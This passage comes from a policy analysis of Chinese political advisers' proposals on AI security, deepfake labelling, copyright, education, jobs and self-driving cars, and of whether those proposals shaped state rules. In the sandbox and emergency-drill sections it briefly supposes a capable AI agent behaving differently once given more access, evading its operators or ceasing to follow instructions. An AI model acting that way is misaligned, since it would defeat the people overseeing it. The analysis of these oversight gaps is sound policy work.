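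Both men would profit from much of what they recommend. In June 2026 Qi called AI security a "golden" area for growth and urged government bodies and companies to spend more on it. According to Huanqiu's *Three Kinds of Security Demand Surge in the AI Era* (2026), he said that American civilian federal agencies always spend more than 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, while China's share had been under 2% for years. In 2023 he put China's share at around 3%. He also seems to compare American government agencies with Chinese organisations in general, which may exaggerate the gap.

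The charter's rule against self-interest has evidently not kept business interests out of proposals, since the CPPCC's English website carries Zhou's request for state support for companies with both security and AI skills. Zhou and Qi also have real expertise, and Qi's company detected attacks on DeepSeek in early 2025. Their advice deserves most weight where it would help even if customers bought nothing from 360 or Qi-Anxin, mainly on testing standards, clear responsibility and tighter permissions.

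### Miao Wei and the language of emergency response

Unlike Zhou and Qi, Miao Wei, the former industry minister and a vice-chairman of the CPPCC's economic committee, has no security company to promote. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) translates his article in People's Daily of 11 March 2026. The article is not a filed proposal, but it covers government procedure in more detail than Zhou or Qi do. Most of it concerns factories, finance and computing power, the traditional business of his old ministry.

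Miao's regulatory sandbox would limit the scale of each trial and exempt companies from some current rules. The government would set conditions for entering and leaving the sandbox, and companies would have to meet security, ethics and emergency requirements. He cites a data training base that a Beijing development zone opened in 2024. A sandbox suits products whose failures are small and visible. It is less suitable for testing whether a capable agent might evade its operators, because the agent could behave differently once it has more access.

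He also wants several government departments to run a joint emergency system for AI, with regular drills in self-driving cars, health care and financial technology. The drills would simulate deepfakes, "model poisoning" (corrupting a model through its training) and "adversarial samples" (inputs altered to make a model err). This is one of the more practical ideas from a member, because a drill can expose problems before a real failure does, such as nobody having the authority to suspend a medical system. But all three scenarios involve someone misusing or attacking AI, so officials would not practise stopping a system that has stopped following instructions.

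Internationally, Miao suggests starting with pilot schemes on cross-border data and crimes that use information technology, areas where countries already need each other's help. He expects these to build trust for broader rules.

The emergency plan echoes Xi Jinping's remarks to the party's Political Bureau on 25 April 2025, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, uses nearly the same formula:

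| Date | Source | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping | "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" |
| March 2026 | Miao Wei | "technological monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" |
| July 2026 | Members at the CPPCC's AI Plus meeting | Regular risk monitoring and early warning |
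| September 2026 | State security minister Chen Yixin | A supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning |

Miao quotes Xi throughout the article, so he was elaborating on an existing instruction. His own contribution was the choice of industries and scenarios for the drills. Like Qi, the Five-Year Plan calls for managing risks over an AI system's whole life, but the only dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

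China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises an article in which Chen, the state security minister, warned of political rumours, foreign intelligence gathering, leaks through foreign AI products, and AI that helps attackers find flaws in computer systems. He called for stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. Zhou and Qi share his concern about cyberattacks, but Chen's "AI security" also includes protecting the political system. An official AI security platform could therefore monitor speech as well as dangerous models.

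Later that month, Economic Daily's *Protecting AI Innovation through Safety Governance* (2026) reported the release of version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Like earlier versions, it classifies risks and matches them with technical and administrative responses.

### Chips, data, talent and general AI

Other members see dependence on foreign technology as the greater danger. In March 2026 He Han, chairman of the technology company Tianyu Digital, said in an interview that most Chinese models still relied on foreign open-source frameworks and algorithms, and that Chinese applications would be in trouble if the suppliers closed them or restricted China's access. Miao's article, published a day later, described Chinese companies as leaders in open-source models. Both claims can be true, since a leading model may still depend on foreign tools. He Han wanted a state-backed platform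 for sharing models and data, and common software that would let developers use chips from different Chinese makers without rewriting their programs.

Guo Yufeng, a CPPCC member and deputy general manager of the processor maker Phytium, asked for trials that would replace foreign chips, operating systems and industrial software together in fields such as electric power and chemicals. Phytium would stand to gain orders from this. He also wanted the law to set limits on what AI agents may do.

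Kou Gang, a professor at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, complained in March 2023 that access from China to many foreign training datasets was blocked or limited. He proposed special funds for high-quality Chinese datasets, with strict control of labelling and updates. He also worried about models leaking personal data and commercial secrets, and wanted clear legal limits on generative AI.

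In March 2026, Wang Jing, chief executive of Newland Technology Group, proposed that the state train specialists who understand AI technology, ethics and law together. She said China lacked such people, which left ethics reviews and risk assessments without enough qualified staff. She also wanted the state to judge researchers partly on how well they prevent risks. Zhou's request for talent that year was more commercial, for people who could combine AI with a business.

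Scientists do not necessarily put more emphasis on danger. In March 2023, Zhu Songchun, a member who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared the strategic value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, to that of the "atomic bomb". He proposed that China pursue AGI with the priority it once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite, and build research, industry and funding around domestically controlled technology. An institute like his would obviously benefit. At a CPPCC lecture in 2024, he took questions about attacks on AI and how to control it, but *CPPCC hosts science lecture on general AI* (Zhang, 2024) does not include his answers.

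Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who founded Alibaba's cloud business, also stressed AI's benefits. In China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026), he discusses jobs and compares AI to paper and electricity. The Five-Year Plan cautiously supports Zhu's position. It calls for "exploring pathways" to AGI but sets no date for reaching it.

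### How often members mention extreme risks

Analysts abroad have mostly read members' proposals as evidence about industrial strategy. ChinaTalk's editor saw Zhu's proposal as a sign of a continuing race between China and the United States. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* cites Zhou's praise for DeepSeek's open-source strategy, though it wrongly calls him an NPC representative. Tracking People's Daily treats Miao's article as an important guide to elite thinking on AI, but expresses less confidence than he does that new jobs will replace old ones.

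*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, focuses on safety proposals. It reports that Zhou, Qi and the NPC deputy Zong Qiang were alarmed about cybersecurity and wanted to use AI to defend against attacks, and it also mentions Miao's proposed emergency system. Qi's remark about human control is the only warning of an extreme risk it includes. The coverage of members' 2023 proposals contains no such warnings, and one member, Lian Yuming, told people not to worry about AI replacing humans. Members therefore seem to rarely mention extreme risks in their public proposals, though journalists choose what to quote, and proposals without a famous author may get no coverage.

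Chinese officials and scientists publicly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. At the Two Sessions of 2026, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Later that month Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, told the China Development Forum that people must never let AI acquire abilities beyond their control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026). In an interview published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first in developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities.

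Researchers have also begun to measure the risks of AI models. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Concordia AI presented a new version of a platform that tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI Enters the Age of Agents* (2026). Standards like those Zhou proposed for large models in 2024 could draw on this kind of testing to cover a model's own behaviour as well as its misuse by others.

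## Proposals on deepfakes, copyright, children, jobs and self-driving cars

CPPCC members have also asked the state to protect people from more everyday harms, such as deepfake fraud, unpaid use of authors' books, and the loss of jobs to AI. The state has since acted on several of these subjects, and the timing helps show whether a member's proposal could have prompted the action. A proposal made after officials published a draft rule cannot have started that rule, although it may have supported the draft or changed its details. An earlier proposal could have started the rule, but its date is fairly weak evidence of influence because officials may already have been planning the same thing.

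### Face-swap fraud and the labelling rules

In March 2025 the actor Jin Dong, a CPPCC member, asked for stricter rules against the malicious use of AI. Many fans of his television dramas had fallen for scams that used AI-generated videos of him, according to Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* (2025). Fu Jing of the Financial Associated Press (2025) reported that two other members, Gan Huatian, a professor at West China Hospital, and Enzat Tohti, from Xinjiang, planned proposals on false information made with AI. Enzat Tohti wanted quick legislation, stricter supervision and more responsibility for platforms. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) gives the example of pictures of a "buried boy" that spread widely online after an earthquake in Tibet that January, before the authorities found they were AI-generated.

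Much of the press attention that month went to business leaders who are NPC deputies, including Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi, Li Dongsheng of TCL and Zhong Zheng of Midea.

On 14 March, three days after the Two Sessions ended, four government bodies published rules on labelling AI-generated content. Companies that provide AI services must add labels that people can see or hear, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. App stores must check whether an app offers generative AI, and users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) mentions the proposals by Jin and Lei just before it describes these duties. A reader could easily conclude that the state had answered the two men within days, but the rules were much older than their proposals:

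| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Rules on online audio and video require clear labels on false content made with deep learning |
| January 2022 | Draft rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media, include labels |
| November 2022 | Final deep synthesis rules, in force from January 2023 |
| August 2023 | A national standards committee publishes a draft guide to labelling |
| 14 September 2024 | First public draft of the labelling measures, with a draft technical standard |
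| 28 February 2025 | Final technical standard |
| 4 March 2025 | The CPPCC's annual session opens |
| 7 March 2025 | Four government bodies sign the final measures |
| 14 March 2025 | Publication of the measures |
| 1 September 2025 | Measures and standard take effect |

The technical standard was therefore final before the session opened. The four bodies signed the measures on the fourth day of the Two Sessions, according to the date on the official notice. The CPPCC sends proposals to ministries only after its session closes, so Jin's proposal could not have reached the regulators through the official channel in time.

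The public could comment on the draft measures until 14 October 2024, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). SESEC's *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content* reports that the comment period for the standard ended a month later, and describes how the European Union Chamber of Commerce collected companies' views. These comment periods were the time to change the details, and by March 2025 a CPPCC member could do little more than show support.

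One CPPCC proposal came before the 2024 draft. In March 2024, Qiu Huadong warned that fake voices and videos could violate people's rights and confuse the public. But the proposal was mainly about copyright, and regulators had by then required some labels for over four years. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the 2023 guide specified that a notice such as "AI-Generated" would fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high.

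When the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explained the final measures, it said that society had widely called for faster legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms. These are almost exactly the three things Enzat Tohti had requested. The measures were nearly finished when he made his requests, so he was most likely repeating demands that were already common.

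Li Dongsheng, the NPC deputy, asked the government to speed up the rules, so he evidently knew they were coming. He also wanted a specific scale of penalties for companies that fail to label content, with a delay before it applied. The measures as issued include no such scale and leave punishment to existing laws and the authorities that enforce them.

Members' later proposals address harms that labelling rules cannot prevent, such as blackmail, since a blackmailer has no reason to label a fake. Xiao Xinguang, a CPPCC member who chairs the security company Antiy, told Huanqiu in March 2026 that two of his colleagues had received face-swap blackmail after appearing on a television programme. The criminals had followed news programmes, looked for the guests' contact details and sent them fabricated material. Xiao also said that victims can usually complain to a platform only about a particular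 post, and cannot ask it to protect their image more generally. He wanted the state to treat deepfakes as a matter of public safety, and courts to punish crimes more heavily when the criminal used AI.

Honest companies don't always label their content either. In Huanqiu's report on fake videos that sell goods to older people, the lawyer Zhao Yihan says some providers ignored the labelling duties in the 2022 rules. Stricter enforcement might therefore have helped Jin's fans more than more rules would.

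### Who shaped the deepfake rules

The most detailed account of how these rules began is Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. It traces the terms and requirements in each regulation back to the people who first raised them.

The public debate grew quickly in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. By April the legislature had added a ban on such forgeries to the draft Civil Code. China Daily reported that Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator, told the legislature that "some authorities" had raised the problem. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese app store within days, and many people worried about their privacy. The Cyberspace Administration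 and two other bodies issued the audio and video rules that November. Sheehan thinks they were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao.

Officials were also preparing a more thorough response. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which chose deepfakes as one of its first three subjects. The committee began asking companies in January 2020 for examples of software that makes or detects deepfakes. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed deepfakes among internet problems that needed regulation by 2025.

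Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, influenced the wording of the rules. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology, and suggested "deep synthesis" instead. The regulator's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term. The draft also covered AI-generated text and images, so Tencent may have helped to bring more of its own business under the rules.

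In Sheehan's account, the bureau of the Cyberspace Administration that writes such a regulation consults lawyers, engineers and companies, sometimes more than a hundred experts, and may ask some of them to draft parts of it. The draft goes to the agency's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and back to the ministries before the final version.

The CPPCC does not appear in his account. It may still have played a part, since most of the drafting took place in private and some of the experts may have held CPPCC seats. Its consultative meeting of December 2020, where members asked for a law on speech synthesis, also came a year before the deep synthesis draft. But the regulator's technical committee had by then been working for well over a year. The members may have encouraged officials to continue, though it is hard to credit them with more.

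### Copyright and personal data

Qiu's proposal of March 2024 was one of the more precise requests from a member. In Global Times' *China should adopt regulations to address AI copyright infringements* (2024), he complains that developers commonly train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, and that the owners cannot find out how a model uses them. He wanted new regulations under the Copyright Law to do four things:

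- bar developers from training on protected works without legal authorisation, and keep training outside "fair use", the exception that lets people use a work without asking
- deny copyright to anything AI makes without human creative input
- say how much human involvement a work needs for protection, and how to measure it
- make it possible to trace the use of copyrighted material

In March 2025, Wu Yiqin, a CPPCC member and deputy head of the China Writers Association, asked the state to work faster on standards for copyright in AI and to write regulations, according to China Daily.

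Courts had begun ruling on these questions before either man raised them. The Beijing Internet Court had given copyright protection to an AI-generated picture because of its creator's intellectual input, and awarded the creator 500 yuan. In April 2024 it ruled for a voice-over artist whose recordings a media company had passed to an AI developer without her consent, finding that both companies had infringed her rights. In February 2025, a month before Wu spoke, a court in Wuhan ruled for a woman whose AI-made art had appeared in an advertisement without permission.

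In March 2026 the Supreme People's Court said it would draft judicial policies on the originality of AI-generated content and the legality of training data, according to Barbara Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Qiu had raised both subjects two years earlier, so he could have influenced the court. But the court also had its own reason to act, since Qiu had noted that Chinese courts were reaching inconsistent decisions.

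The court issued guidelines on AI disputes later that year. In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that anyone who digitally copies a person's face or voice needs that person's authorisation, and that courts can order a violation to stop before a case ends. This would help people in Jin's position, although the Civil Code already provided for such orders. Shen does not mention training data, but he says that liability depends on fault. If courts apply this to copyright, Qiu's request for traceability would matter even more, because an author who cannot see what a company put into its model will struggle to prove that the company was at fault.

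The state already collects some of the information Qiu wanted. Since 2022 many providers have had to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan found that the filing form has fields for listing training datasets and stating whether the data include biometric features or identity information. The regulator publishes only a small part of this because of concerns about trade secrets, so writers and private individuals can't use the published filings to check whether a model contains their work or data.

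A CPPCC proposal on facial recognition came well before a dedicated rule. In March 2021 the Revolutionary Committee of the Kuomintang planned a collective proposal to regulate the technology and protect personal information, according to Global Times' *Law on collection of facial recognition data to be proposed* (2021). The regulator's rules on facial recognition came after its 2023 rules on generative AI. However, members had already debated the problem in 2020, and the gap of more than two years between the proposal and the rules makes the proposal's effect difficult to judge.

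In March 2026, Xu Lijin, a CPPCC member who runs a robotics company in Anhui, raised concerns that people had begun using AI glasses to film others secretly. According to The World of Chinese's *Two Sessions Proposals You Shouldn’t Miss in 2026* (2026), he wanted recording devices to show when they are on and to be traceable from factory to user. He also wanted a separate criminal offence for secretly recording private spaces.

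### Children and schools

Before Xu Kun warned of "intellectual laziness" in March 2026, members had made more formal requests about AI in education, mostly asking for more of it. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, planned a proposal to spread the teaching of generative AI. According to China Youth Daily (2024), he wanted schools to share course materials and computing power, and companies to give students practical experience. A year earlier, in iChongqing's *Reform Education to Foster Responsible Use of ChatGPT* (2023), Gao Xinbo, president of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, called for schools to teach students to use AI legally and responsibly.

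In January 2025, the party and the State Council published an education plan for 2024 to 2035 that promotes using AI to change how schools teach. Zhang and Gao spoke early enough to have contributed to it, but so did many educators and companies. Xu spoke over a year after the plan came out and supported its direction. He said AI would free teachers from repetitive work and bring good teaching to more places, but he asked that students use it "in moderation".

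Lü Hongbing raised the risk to children from chatbots in March 2025. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions, including a special mode for minors. Lü may have influenced the draft, since nine months is long enough for a proposal to reach the people writing a rule, but many others were also worried about such chatbots.

### Jobs

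In March 2025 Li Jinghong, a CPPCC member and professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law that would include employment protection. His main aim was to help the industry. In Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025), he lists fears about jobs among the public attitudes that hold the technology back. The article does not specify what protection workers would get.

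Lü Guoquan, a CPPCC member and director of the general office of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, told Procuratorate Daily (2025) that platforms and AI were making violations of workers' rights larger in scale and harder to see. A union can support a lawsuit only if a worker first brings one, so it can do nothing when nobody dares to sue. Lü wanted the law to let public prosecutors send an employer a formal recommendation, sue it in the public interest, or press a labour inspectorate to do its job, with unions supplying the leads. This would suit cases in which an algorithm treats thousands of people slightly unfairly and none of them loses enough to go to court.

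The state's own plans took a different approach. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. In January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it would issue documents on AI and jobs, as China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports. The delegate in that headline, Ma Yide, is an NPC deputy. In March 2026 he proposed that companies assess the effect on jobs before replacing people with AI on a large scale, and that the state extend unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs. His proposal came after both announcements, so it could only have added detail to them. Li's proposal came first, but he did not ask for anything as specific as an assessment.

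The evidence of influence is stronger for an earlier rule on work. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set times so short that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms then required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. People who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the public anger had led to this clause. None of the CPPCC proposals on AI and jobs has comparable evidence behind it.

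### Self-driving cars

Members asked for a law on autonomous driving at their December 2020 meeting. Three months later, the Ministry of Public Security included an article on self-driving cars in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. The ministry had probably started the draft before the meeting, since ministries rarely prepare a revision of a whole statute in three months. The NPC Standing Committee did not give a revision its first reading until 25 August 2026.

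Under the new draft, a manufacturer or importer that denies responsibility for a self-driving car's violation must produce evidence that the self-driving function was not to blame, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). A car with driver assistance counts as an ordinary car, so the driver remains responsible. Companies must also tell buyers clearly which kind of car they are selling.

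The hardest question in the 2020 inquiry was who pays after an accident, and the draft provisions resolve only part of it. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully cover compensation, product liability or criminal liability. They also leave open who is responsible while a person is taking over from the car. He warned that a carmaker could switch the system off or tamper with its records to escape blame, and he wanted clearer rules on how long companies must keep the data. The Supreme People's Court's guidelines address another part of the question by dividing liability for accidents involving driver assistance among the driver, manufacturer and seller.

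### Medical AI and humanoid robots

Wang Ningli, a CPPCC member and eye specialist at Beijing Tongren Hospital, proposed in March 2025 that hospitals share and accept each other's test results. This would spare patients repeat tests and, he said, improve medical AI by better organizing large amounts of health data. China's health authorities had issued rules on accepting other hospitals' results in 2022, so Wang was asking them to extend an existing policy. Lu Lin and Liu Zhongjun, the doctors quoted that month on the safety of medical AI, are NPC deputies.

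In an interview with China Electronics News (2025), CPPCC member Xu Lijin warned that humanoid robots could injure people and leak data, and that regulation was incomplete. He asked for support for companies' first machines, trial sites in places such as factories and care homes, and a shared library of data from those sites. Trial sites might reveal some hazards, but none of the three requests is a safety rule. The interview appeared two days after the government's annual work report first mentioned "embodied" AI, meaning AI with a physical body.

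| Subject | Member and request | State action | Order of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Jin Dong, 2025: stricter rules on AI fraud | Draft in September 2024, final text in March 2025 | Request after draft |
| Copyright | Wu Yiqin, 2025: standards and regulations | Supreme court promises judicial policies, March 2026 | Request first, but after court rulings |
| Education | Zhang Yunquan, 2024: teach generative AI | National education plan, January 2025 | Request first |
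| Jobs | Li Jinghong, 2025: employment protection in an AI law | Party decision in October 2025, ministry announcement in January 2026 | Request first |
| Self-driving cars | Members' meeting, 2020: a law on autonomous driving | Ministry draft in March 2021, first reading in August 2026 | Request first |
| Medical AI | Wang Ningli, 2025: shared test results | Rules on accepting results, 2022 | Request after rules |
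| Humanoid robots | Xu Lijin, 2025: support, trial sites and shared data | Government work report, 5 March 2025 | Same week |
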